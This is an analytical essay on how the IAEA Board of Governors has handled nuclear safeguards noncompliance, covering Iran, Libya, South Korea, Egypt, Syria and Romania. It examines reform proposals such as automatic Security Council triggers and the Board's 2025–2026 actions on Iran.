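The Council's resolutions made it illegal in every country, including Russia and China, to sell Iran the listed parts for centrifuges and missiles, which American law could not do alone. Resolution 1929 also gave other governments a basis for harsher measures of their own. European leaders presented their 2010 financial restrictions as implementing that resolution and going beyond it, and a European oil embargo followed in July 2012. The United States meanwhile threatened to cut off foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank. Iran's crude oil exports fell by roughly half, and within about a year it was negotiating seriously. The six governments could also offer to lift the UN sanctions, and Iran accepted deep cuts in its enrichment to have them lifted. On this account, the Board's 2006 report made possible a coalition that no American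 president could have assembled alone.

The argument that the Council hardened Iran's position starts with inspections. Two days after the Board's vote, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access, and did not resume for almost ten years. It also withdrew from the early-notice rule days after resolution 1747. Its centrifuges multiplied in the meantime. Because the Council had made full suspension a legal demand, a compromise on limited enrichment also became a retreat for both Iran's leaders and the governments that had voted for the demand. The reformist politician Mehdi Karroubi argued in 2010 that sanctions would strengthen Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government by giving it an excuse to suppress the opposition.

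Both accounts are overstated. Iran announced that it would resume enrichment before the Board reported it to the Council, and it had designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges years earlier, so the report can't have caused most of the expansion. It did cause inspectors to lose access sooner. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret work was exposed. If they were right, the IAEA's investigation had a large effect on Iran before the Council took up the case.

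The UN sanctions by themselves did not stop enrichment, and Russia and China had insisted on exempting the trade and banking whose loss might have hurt Iran most. The oil and banking sanctions of 2010 to 2012 are a more likely reason for Iran's return to serious talks. But by later American accounts, US officials signaled in Oman in March 2013 that they could accept limited enrichment. That June, Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the suspensions of 2003 and 2004, won Iran's presidential election. The economic damage, the American concession and the change of president came so close together that nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. The talks could not have succeeded without the concession, since Iran had refused full suspension under four rounds of UN sanctions.

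The period after 2018 offers a rough test of which sanctions mattered more to Iran, because American sanctions returned more than seven years before UN sanctions did. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year. When it began to abandon those limits in May 2019, it asked the governments still in the deal for protection from American sanctions.

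## Why similar findings were handled differently, and the proposals for automatic reporting

While the Board was deciding what to do about Iran between 2003 and 2005, it also dealt with undeclared nuclear work in Libya, South Korea and Egypt. It found Libya in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council straight away, though without seeking any penalty. It made no finding on South Korea or Egypt. Findlay counts these three among eight cases, with Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Romania in 1992 and Syria in 2011. Goldschmidt, the former head of the safeguards department, wrote in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistencies between these cases.

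### Five other cases

| State | What came to light | Who disclosed it | The Board's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Romania's new government | Chair's statement citing noncompliance; report to the Council for information | No penalty |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret enrichment programme and weapon design documents | Libya, after months of talks with Britain and the United States | Finding of noncompliance; report for information only | Praise from the Council's president; return to routine inspection in 2008 |
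| South Korea, 2004 | Small experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium | South Korea, while preparing a declaration | No finding; chair's summary expressing "serious concern" | No report to the Council; a clean conclusion for 2007 |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium, thorium, experiments and facilities | IAEA staff, from scientific publications | No finding; chair's summary endorsing the Director General's report | No report to the Council; issues "no longer outstanding" in 2008 |
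| Syria, 2011 | A destroyed building that was "very likely a nuclear reactor" | The United States, seven months after Israel bombed it | Finding of noncompliance and report, by 17 votes to 6 | No action by the Council |

Romania's new government requested a special inspection, which confirmed that a research institute had secretly separated plutonium under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Blix told the Board that safeguards were not designed to detect such tiny amounts, but that states still had to observe their agreements. The governors adopted no resolution, and the Agency barely publicized the episode. ElBaradei later wrote that the new government wanted "to further discredit the former Communist president".

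Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced on 19 December 2003 that he was giving up his weapons programmes. British and American specialists had already visited more than ten Libyan sites without telling the IAEA. Libya had worked on enrichment for over a decade. ElBaradei reported a "breach", the word he had used for Iran three months earlier, but in March 2004 the Board of Governors called it noncompliance. According to Findlay, Libya had Iraq in mind and wanted reassurance that no Security Council member would use the report as grounds for an attack. Other governments saw that lenient treatment might encourage Iran to cooperate. The Council's five permanent members all sat on the Board and must at least have gone along with the lenient treatment. In April 2004 the United States stopped applying one of its main sanctions laws to Libya, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council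 itself.

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. It said it had discovered this while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors then learned of uranium conversion and plutonium experiments in the 1980s. The government said it had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them. ElBaradei reported "a matter of serious concern" and did not use the word "breach". The disclosure was less spontaneous than it looked, because South Korea had refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and had refused to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999.

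IAEA staff learned of Egypt's undeclared nuclear work from scientific articles, not from Egypt, and inspectors visited in October 2004. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used to make uranium hexafluoride), 3 kilograms of uranium metal, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, reported "repeated failures" to the Board in February 2005. He blamed sloppiness and poor oversight, and said there was no evidence of a weapons programme.

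Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008. After an IAEA official mentioned the particles at a conference, Egypt's ambassador wrote to accuse the Agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei replied that unless Egypt withdrew the letter, he would give the Board a detailed account of the disorder that inspectors had found earlier. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

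Syria's case began when Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. The United States told the IAEA the following April that it believed the building was a reactor not yet in operation. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after razing the ruins and putting up a new building. Their samples contained chemically processed uranium. Syria claimed that the uranium came from Israeli bombs and that the building had been a missile plant, and refused to let the inspectors return. Western governments pressed ElBaradei to request a special inspection, but he saw no legal basis for one. Findlay finds this odd, since there was plenty of evidence of undeclared work.

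Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, told the Board in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board found noncompliance on 9 June, with 11 governors abstaining. In 2015 Findlay called this the most divisive vote the Board had held on noncompliance. Russia, which voted against the finding, as did China, argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council took no action, and Islamic State took control of the site during the civil war that followed.

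The investigation did not progress again until 2024, when inspectors took samples at three places the Agency had linked to Dair Alzour. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi access. The Agency was still trying to establish what Syria had built when Grossi reported in September 2025, fourteen years after the Board's finding, that samples from one of the three places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The new authorities said they could not explain the particles.

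### Gravity, cooperation, alliances and precedent

The seriousness of a case explains part of this pattern. The Board found noncompliance where it had evidence of a weapons programme or a hidden reactor, while inspectors saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt. But seriousness does not explain why the Board reported a trace of plutonium in Romania but not Egypt's much larger record of failures. Goldschmidt also points out that Iran had tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of hexafluoride, and the Board did not treat that as trivial.

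Cooperation explains what follows a noncompliance finding better than it explains whether the Board makes one. Romania and Libya confessed and opened their sites, and the Board reported them without seeking a penalty. Syria obstructed inspectors, and the Board reported it without the softening phrase used for the other two. Like Romania and Libya, South Korea confessed and opened its sites, but the Board made no finding of noncompliance.

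Alliances clearly affected South Korea's treatment. The US State Department was divided over whether to report the case to the Council. John Bolton suggested doing so, and some suspected he wanted to make it easier to report Iran. Other officials did not want an ally put in the same category as Iran, and South Korea lobbied hard in Washington with the same argument. At the Board, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting. ElBaradei took this as vindication, since the United States had been demanding an automatic report on Iran. But Libya was also treated gently, though it had few friends in the West.

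Goldschmidt thinks reporting South Korea in November 2004 would have been politically embarrassing, since the Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance and South Korea was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea. He also thinks the governors probably took South Korea's treatment into account three months later, when they did not report Egypt.

South Korea is the best test of these explanations, because the governors could have reported its breach to the Security Council for information only, as they had done with Libya eight months earlier. South Korea's cooperation and the tiny quantities involved were good reasons not to punish it, but such a report would not have been a punishment. It would have grouped South Korea with Libya and North Korea, and made the delay over Iran harder to defend. Politics therefore seems the likelier reason that the Board made no finding of noncompliance.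 The decision did little harm in South Korea itself, since by 2007 the Agency could conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But it gave other governments an example of serious, undeclared enrichment work that the Board had declined to call noncompliance.

### Attempts to define noncompliance

During the South Korean debate, Australia told the Board that "not every safeguards breach amounts to non-compliance" and suggested reserving the term for breaches with possible implications for peace and security. Findlay replies that the implications of small breaches do not become clear in time. North Korea and South Korea both had modest quantities of undeclared plutonium, but only North Korea's turned out to be part of a weapons programme.

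To give governors more guidance, John Carlson, formerly Australia's chief safeguards official, proposed that they ask whether the state had diverted material, and whether its undeclared work involved enrichment or reprocessing on a significant scale. They would also consider whether its breaches formed a systematic pattern, whether it had obstructed inspectors, and its overall record. Peter Jenkins, the former British governor, examined the cases that the Board had found serious enough to report. In all of them, he said, inspectors had reported undeclared work related to material for weapons, nuclear material outside safeguards, concealment, deliberate breaches, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make a bomb.

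Jenkins published his list in September 2010. Nine months later, the Board found Syria in noncompliance because of an undeclared building, not undeclared material. American intelligence had indicated that no nuclear fuel had gone into the reactor. A governor who treated the list as a definition could have cited this as a reason to vote against the finding. Jenkins opposes a precise definition and prefers to let the Board compare each new case with earlier ones, as judges do.

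Findlay does not think any list would settle much. An accused state would dispute whether a quantity was "significant", whether a pattern was "systematic" or whether an intention had been proved. Governors would also still consider things no guideline would include, such as whether the state is an ally and whether the Council would act. Carlson himself warns against a rigid approach.

Goldschmidt accepts that some cases will be borderline but thinks these were not. He considers it noncompliance to leave nuclear material undeclared over a long period or to conceal it deliberately. He gives a good answer to one excuse made for Egypt, that its scientists had published some of the work. If publication were a defence, a state could publish an article somewhere about its secret experiments and claim a minor reporting oversight when inspectors found them.

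The comparison with judges shows a weakness in the Board's practice. Courts can follow precedent because they state what they have decided. In the summary on South Korea, the chair gave reasons for leniency, including the small quantities and the corrective action, but did not state whether the breaches amounted to noncompliance, so a future governor could cite the summary in support of either view.

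### Who states the facts and who judges

Since 2003 the Secretariat has left it to the Board to decide whether to call a breach "noncompliance". Findlay supports this because the evidence may justify a report but not an outright accusation, and the Agency would lose credibility if the Board rejected the accusation. He adds that a report without the word may be enough to make a state cooperate, and that if the Director General used it, governors would come under pressure to agree and send the case to the Council. Findlay admits that a state can use the extra time to stall or destroy evidence, as he thinks Iran and Syria did.

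In February 2010, while Syria was refusing an inspection at a declared research reactor, the Agency's legal adviser told governors at a briefing that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". American diplomats reported that he had audibly begun to say "violation" and stopped himself. Olli Heinonen, then head of the safeguards department, complained privately that Syria had handed the Agency "a golden ticket" and said he would have called the refusal noncompliance.

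In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt argues that the Secretariat should use the word "noncompliance", because whether a state has broken its agreement is a technical and legal question to be answered without regard to politics. He says ElBaradei's softer language in 2003 may have politicised work that should have stayed factual, and he quotes ElBaradei's statement of November 2002 that the response to noncompliance should be "zero tolerance". Under Goldschmidt's proposal, the Board of Governors would still make the formal finding and could decide that the circumstances did not call for one.

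Goldschmidt proposes that any special report by the Director General on a particular state should count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly says otherwise. He anticipates the objection that staff would then write fewer such reports and put serious breaches into the less detailed annual report on all states. He thinks this unlikely, because a breach that the Secretariat had played down might later turn out to be part of a secret programme, which would ruin the Secretariat's credibility. The Libyan case also showed that the Board could soften a report's effects.

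This answers the objection only in part. Heinonen told American diplomats that he would not believe member states would support a special inspection in Syria until he saw them support an ordinary one. Staff who weigh their chances of support this way might well hesitate to make a report that carried a more serious charge. Findlay adds that a Director General could write "otherwise" into the report, which would leave everything as it was.

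The cases suggest that the Secretariat's wording mattered less than either side supposes. The Board found Iran, Libya and Syria in noncompliance based on reports that never used the word. In the South Korean and Egyptian cases, the Board had a detailed list of failures and chose not to find noncompliance. Using the word in those reports would have made that choice more embarrassing, but the Board could still have made it.

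Like Goldschmidt, Findlay wants the Board to tell the Council about every case of noncompliance, at least for information, even where the breach looks minor or the state is already correcting it. Goldschmidt wants a rule requiring this, while Findlay would rely on the governors to make it their practice. After the South Korean and Egyptian cases, it is hard to have much confidence in practice alone. Goldschmidt also wants the Board to declare retrospectively that both countries were in noncompliance. Findlay thinks this would be unfair to states that had already answered for their conduct, and doubts that any of the governments involved would agree.

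Nobody has settled who decides that a state is back in compliance, either. The United States feared that ElBaradei might clear Iran on his own authority, so in September 2008 it sought a Board resolution on Libya to establish that the decision belonged to the Board. The Board adopted a resolution that only repeated his conclusion that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage". The Board never formally cleared Iraq. Amano wrote to the Security Council about Iraq's "excellent cooperation" in March 2010, and the Council lifted its remaining weapons-related sanctions that December.

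### A standing resolution by the Security Council

Goldschmidt's more ambitious proposal is for the Council to agree on its response in advance, before its members know which state will be accused and have an ally to defend. He argues that states break their agreements in the hope that at least one permanent member will protect them from sanctions for economic or geopolitical reasons.

Under Goldschmidt's proposal, if the Board had found a state in noncompliance and the state was not cooperating properly, the Agency could ask for wider inspection rights. The Council would grant these automatically under Chapter VII, through a "temporary complementary protocol". If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was fully applying the protocol, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If the state still refused, the Council would call on all governments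 to end military cooperation with it, including supplies of equipment. Goldschmidt chose this penalty because it would not hurt ordinary citizens.

He believes that if such a resolution had existed before 2002, Britain, France and Germany would not have made their October 2003 bargain with Iran. The Agency would also have had binding rights that go beyond the Additional Protocol and that only the Council can give it.

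Each stage of this design requires a new resolution that the Council "would automatically adopt", but a permanent member could still veto it. For the measures to be automatic, the standing resolution would have to impose them itself once the Board made its finding.

Christopher Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, objected to this kind of trigger. Ford had attended Board meetings on Iran for the US State Department from 2003. He was answering Goldschmidt and Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official. Ramberg's timetable began with a demand for compliance in the first week, followed by a trade embargo in the third, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth.

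As a lawyer, Ford at first doubted that the Council could use Chapter VII against a hypothetical future offender, but he found no persuasive reason why it could not. The Council had already used Chapter VII to impose general duties on all states in resolution 1540 of 2004, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, so the legal objection is largely answered.

His main objection was that an automatic rule would let a vote of the IAEA Board decide whether a country faced binding penalties, although the UN Charter gives the Security Council responsibility for responding to threats to peace. The Council's permanent members would have to agree to stop the measures, rather than to start them. Ford had little faith in the Board as a substitute. He had watched it spend years on Iran in what he called a politicised and counterproductive spectacle, and he feared that giving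 it more power would make this worse.

Ford also asked why the permanent members would accept such an arrangement. Six years later, Russia and China did accept a reversed veto in the snapback procedure for Iran. But that deal covered one country for a limited period, so it is weak evidence that they would give up their veto over an unknown state at the Board's request.

Ford also objected that states could escape the penalties too easily. If the penalties stopped once a state had remedied the breach, a government could hide a plant, admit inspectors when they discovered it, and keep the plant. He compared this to letting burglars buy the stolen goods found on them. This is a strong objection to Ramberg's plan, under which a state avoids the penalties by correcting its violation. Goldschmidt's version mostly avoids the problem, because the extra inspection rights would last until the Secretariat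 and the Board had concluded that the whole country had no undeclared material or activities.

An automatic penalty might also make the Board slower to find noncompliance. In September 2005 Russia and China abstained on the finding against Iran after western governments gave up on reporting Iran to the Council immediately. If the finding had triggered a ban on enrichment, Russia and China would have had a strong reason to vote against it, and other governments might have joined them. Goldschmidt expects a rule agreed in advance to make responses more even-handed. But it could also move the political argument to the earlier vote on noncompliance, where a government can protect its friends by denying that there was any.

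Ford ultimately supported a modest version, limited to wider inspection powers and safeguards that would continue after a state withdrew from the NPT. Most of his objections don't hold against this version, because the Board can already demand access it considers essential and urgent, and would only gain stronger means to do its existing job. But he did not expect the Council to adopt it, because he thought governments lacked the will to make non-proliferation a priority.

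The Council does not appear to have adopted either version. Resolution 1887, passed in September 2009, emphasised that noncompliance must be brought to the Council's attention but set up no automatic response. Goldschmidt was still asking for the binding resolutions two years later in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (2011). When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, the finding triggered no Council measures, and the UN sanctions that returned that September were restored through snapback.

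Council members have given no agreed explanation for this. The most plausible one is Ford's prediction that Russia and China would not give up their freedom to block action. Russia's conduct over Syria supports it. Russia opposed even reporting Syria, its ally, to the Council in 2011, so it had little reason to approve penalties in advance. Western governments might have hesitated too, since the same rule would have applied to South Korea.

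### Acton's proposal: a safeguards breach as a treaty breach

In September 2009, James Acton, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, proposed that NPT members formally agree that noncompliance with a safeguards agreement also violates the treaty, according to a Carnegie event summary. Article III of the NPT obliges members to "accept" safeguards, but governments disagree about whether a state that accepts them and then breaks the rules has violated the article. Settling the question would not force the Security Council to act, but Acton thought it would make inaction harder.

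Acton would go further with the worst cases and presume that they also violate Article II, which forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons. He listed three such cases: diverting a significant quantity of material to an undeclared or unsafeguarded facility, ending safeguards unilaterally, and failing to declare the construction of an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He argued that building a bomb is virtually impossible without doing at least one of these. The day after he spoke, President Barack Obama revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant near Qom.

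Acton's tests give odd results for cases the Board had already considered. ElBaradei's report on South Korea included a failure to provide design information for its enrichment facilities. Read literally, the third test could create a presumption that South Korea had been making nuclear weapons, because of a laboratory experiment that produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The same test does not cover Syria's undeclared building, because it was a reactor. Acton wanted the same response whoever the offender was, and he criticised American silence about South Korea. But his tests would need a threshold for scale, and governments would then argue about the threshold much as they argue about the meaning of noncompliance.

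The narrower claim about Article III is easier to defend because it adds no obligation for states that keep their agreements. It would also remove the argument that an unreported experiment is only a matter between a government and the IAEA's accountants. But the NPT's members do not appear to have adopted the claim.

### Publishing more of the annual report

Findlay and Goldschmidt agree that the annual Safeguards Implementation Report should name more of the states that cause the Agency difficulty. Several leaked editions show what is normally withheld from the public. In 2013, by Findlay's reading, 19 states with an Additional Protocol in force had not submitted their first declaration, and 48 states owed a total of 1,202 declarations. Several governments had limited or refused environmental sampling. One, which the report did not name, denied inspectors access until it had held high-level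 talks with the Agency.

Publicity seems to have pushed some states to submit overdue reports. After the report for 2012 leaked to journalists, five of the eight states with the worst reporting records cleared their backlog within a year. Eight states are a small sample, and some may have been about to catch up anyway. Two editions later, the Secretariat nevertheless removed a column showing each state's percentage of late reports, perhaps because of the leaks.

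The annual reports did not mention Egypt's case again until the edition for 2008, and Goldschmidt complained that this gave the false impression that the Agency had resolved it. In 2011 he added that the Board should ask for an assessment of whether national nuclear accounting offices are independent of the plants they oversee. He wrote that the office had not been fully independent in any of the seven states that the Secretariat had exposed for failing to report material.

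The usual objection is that publication would break the confidentiality that inspections depend on. Findlay answers that late declarations, refused visits and weak accounting offices are not industrial secrets, and that the leaked reports did not breach safeguards confidentiality. He points to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, which posts each member's inspection results online. When it finds a significant safety concern, it gives the state 90 days before telling the public and lets the state comment.

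Unfair blame is a more serious risk. Canada once found that the annual report recorded unmet inspection goals in Canada without explaining that the Agency had been short of staff, although some IAEA officials say it was also at fault. Findlay accepts that states should be able to respond before the Agency names them. He also wants the figures put in context, since a late form from Jamaica poses less risk than one from Denmark, which is responsible for uranium mining activities in Greenland.

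With those protections, the case for publishing records of cooperation is good, and the Board could approve publication without the Security Council. Publication would probably work best on governments that are careless or short of staff. Syria, by contrast, had refused inspectors for three years while the Director General named it in public reports, and it kept refusing after the Board's finding.

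## Iran, 2018 to 2026: the second finding, the strikes and the second report

### Uranium traces and the Board's censures

As the 2015 deal was breaking down, inspectors were also investigating particles of processed uranium they had found at several places Iran had never declared. Such particles do not occur in nature, so either nuclear material or equipment contaminated with it had once been there. The United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) dates the inquiry to 2018. It eventually covered four locations, and by June 2024 Iran had still not explained the particles at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin.

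Most of the suspected work was more than twenty years old, but the Agency could not drop the matter for that reason. A safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and any uranium Iran left out of its accounts in 2000 would still be missing from them. Inspectors wanted a technically credible explanation of the particles and wanted to know where the material or equipment had gone.

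Iran's cooperation shrank during the same years. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal. After assassins killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, parliament passed a law to end inspections under the Additional Protocol. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Natanz, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. The 60 per cent enrichment broke the deal, but Iran's safeguards agreement does not limit enrichment levels as long as Iran declares the material and inspectors can measure it.

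The Board answered with resolutions in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In November 2022 it called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", the phrase it had used against North Korea in 1993, and Iran responded by extending 60 per cent enrichment to Fordow. In June 2024 the American ambassador, Laura Holgate, complained that Iran had repeatedly met the Board's resolutions "with escalation instead of cooperation". She was right about the sequence, but Iran had already been enriching to 60 per cent for 19 months before it began doing so at Fordow, so the resolutions may have affected the timing of Iran's escalation more than its direction.

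In its June 2024 resolution, the Board also asked Iran to readmit several experienced inspectors it had barred, and warned that continued refusal might lead to a comprehensive assessment by the Director General. The Board requested the assessment that November. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*.

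### The finding of 12 June 2025

Grossi concluded in his report that three of the four locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. Murphy reports in the Reuters article *Atomic Watchdog Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-proliferation Obligations* that Grossi considered this broadly consistent with the long-held view that Iran had halted a weapons programme in 2003. Iran denies ever having had a weapons programme.

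The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025, GOV/2025/38), repeated the main conclusions. Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and whatever was stored there had since disappeared. The Agency also could not account for some of the uranium from experiments in making uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. It could not tell whether Iran had used up this uranium, mixed it with declared material or still held it outside safeguards.

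The Board adopted the resolution on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions. It found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which is the test in the safeguards agreement, and that Grossi's inability to vouch for the programme raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4. Each finding would have supported a report to the Council, but the Board said only that it "will address the timing and content" of one. Diplomats told Murphy that reporting Iran would take a second resolution, as it had in 2006.

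The finding therefore rested on Iran's refusal to answer questions about its past. The preamble noted Grossi's serious concern about the growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but the Board did not treat that stock, which inspectors could still measure, as the breach.

The resolution also supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the four sponsors (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) told the Board that its action "creates an opportunity Iran should seize". The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the Agency planned to inspect on 13 June.

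### Did the finding bring on the attack?

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined during the 12-day campaign. The bombing prevented the inspection at Isfahan.

The vote is unlikely to have prompted the attack. Israel could not have prepared such a campaign overnight, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had given the order in November 2024. On the day of the vote, Murphy noted that the United States was already pulling staff out of the Middle East and that President Trump had warned that the region could become dangerous. Trump had also given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and when the bombing began he said it was day 61. The date of the vote followed from the Board's schedule. The Board had asked for the comprehensive report the previous autumn, and June was its next regular meeting after the report arrived.

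The claim that the finding gave the attack political cover is harder to dismiss. A government defending the strikes could now cite a formal decision that nobody could verify Iran's programme as peaceful. But the resolution gave little support to claims of an imminent threat, since it placed the structured programme in the early 2000s and asked for more diplomacy. The Board also cannot authorise force. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was more alarming, and Israel could have cited it without any finding, because the Agency had already been reporting it every quarter.

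On this evidence, the attack was already likely when the finding came, and the finding gave the attack's defenders one more argument. The American role makes the sequence look worse, because the United States sponsored a resolution commending its own talks with Iran and then bombed the country within two weeks. Other governments under investigation may draw a conclusion from that, whatever Israel's reasons for choosing the date.

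### Inspectors leave, and Iran accuses the Agency

The IAEA recorded in September 2025 that Grossi had reported the attack to the Board and the Security Council on the day it began. By the end of June the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation, and a law of early July required approval from its Supreme National Security Council for any inspection. In the following months Iran admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones.

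Iranian officials were angry that the Agency had not condemned the strikes, and they accused it of espionage. Iran's intelligence ministry alleged that the Agency had passed information to Israel that led to the killing of several Iranian scientists, including Fakhrizadeh. No independent body appears to have confirmed this. The Security Council had published Fakhrizadeh's name in its sanctions list of March 2007, so Israel did not need the Agency to identify him. Grossi complained in June 2025 that Iran had obtained highly confidential Agency documents.

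The Agency can do little to clear itself, because proving that it had passed nothing on would require opening its records of who received what, which its confidentiality rules forbid. Iran would have reason to worry even without spies. The Director General's reports on Iran go to the Agency's member states, including Israel and the United States, and journalists often obtain them on the day they circulate. A precise account of where Iran keeps its enriched uranium would help inspectors, but it might also help anyone choosing targets. This may be one reason Iran has withheld such an account since the strikes, though Iranian officials have given other reasons in public.

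### The Cairo arrangement and snapback

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that Iran was failing to perform its part of the 2015 deal. This started the 30-day snapback procedure, less than two months before the right to use it ran out.

In early September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites. The Council then declined to extend the sanctions relief. A last draft resolution from Russia and China, which would have prolonged the deal for six months, failed on 26 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo arrangement, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA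 passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*.

On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Iran to account for its enriched uranium and the state of the bombed sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran replied by formally cancelling the Cairo arrangement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). It had reacted similarly to the Board's report in 2006, when it ended the wider inspections it had allowed voluntarily. It is less clear what the Agency lost this time, because Iran had agreed to the arrangement during the 30 days, and nobody can know whether it would have admitted inspectors to Fordow and Natanz after the deadline.

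Russia and China hold that the sanctions never came back. They argue that the western governments lost the right to invoke snapback by breaking the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (March 2026). China blames the whole crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Both governments add that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran ended with it. Iran agrees, and its ambassador told the Council so in December 2025, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

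The first argument is much stronger against the United States than against the three European governments. They never left the deal, but Iran complained that they had failed to deliver the economic benefits it promised. The second argument depends on the first, because the earlier sanctions returned three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire.

Russia and China have not needed to win the argument, because snapback can restore sanctions over their vetoes but cannot make them help with enforcement. The committee set up under resolution 1737 to oversee the sanctions cannot work normally until the Council's members agree on a chair. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported in September 2026, almost a year after snapback, that the committee still had no chair and no panel of experts.

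### A second war and the resolution of June 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the war also damaged nuclear facilities. The Council could not agree on how to end it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists a resolution to end the war among recent vetoes. By July the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum. According to France's ambassador, in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema's report *Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας ΟΗΕ*, they would stop fighting, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and try to reach a nuclear agreement within 60 days. He also said that Iran had already broken the memorandum's terms.

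On 10 June, while a fragile ceasefire held, the Board adopted another resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). It only "recalls" the Board's earlier finding of noncompliance and gives its date. The Board made that finding in GOV/2025/38, dated 12 June 2025, which uses the operative word "finds". An article in Arms Control Today by Davenport and Rostampour (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites. The Board made the finding a day before the first bomb fell, and it concerned the uranium traces.

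In its June 2026 resolution, the Board deeply regretted that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance in 12 months. It also counted as a failure Iran's refusal to let the Agency verify material that Iran had previously declared, so a dispute about old traces now also covered a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The Board called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to hand over complete inventories and design information and to grant the access needed to check them. It also said it stood ready to address the long-postponed report to the Council, and asked Grossi to report again before its September meeting.

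### The report of 9 September 2026

Grossi's next report described no improvement. Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the preceding three months. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

The resolution, GOV/2026/61, requested the Director General to report it and the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026 to all members of the Agency and to the Council and the General Assembly, "in accordance with the relevant provisions of the IAEA Statute". Grossi was also to send his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Board repeated its call on Iran to remedy its noncompliance and urged it to enter talks "seriously and without preconditions". It also told Grossi to keep reporting before each quarterly meeting and to keep sending those reports to the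 Council, so the case stayed on the Board's own agenda as well.

Diplomats at the closed meeting told Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that 23 members voted in favour, 8 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. One of the 35 members could not vote because it was behind with its payments, according to an Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

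| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Declared Iran's cooperation essential and urgent |
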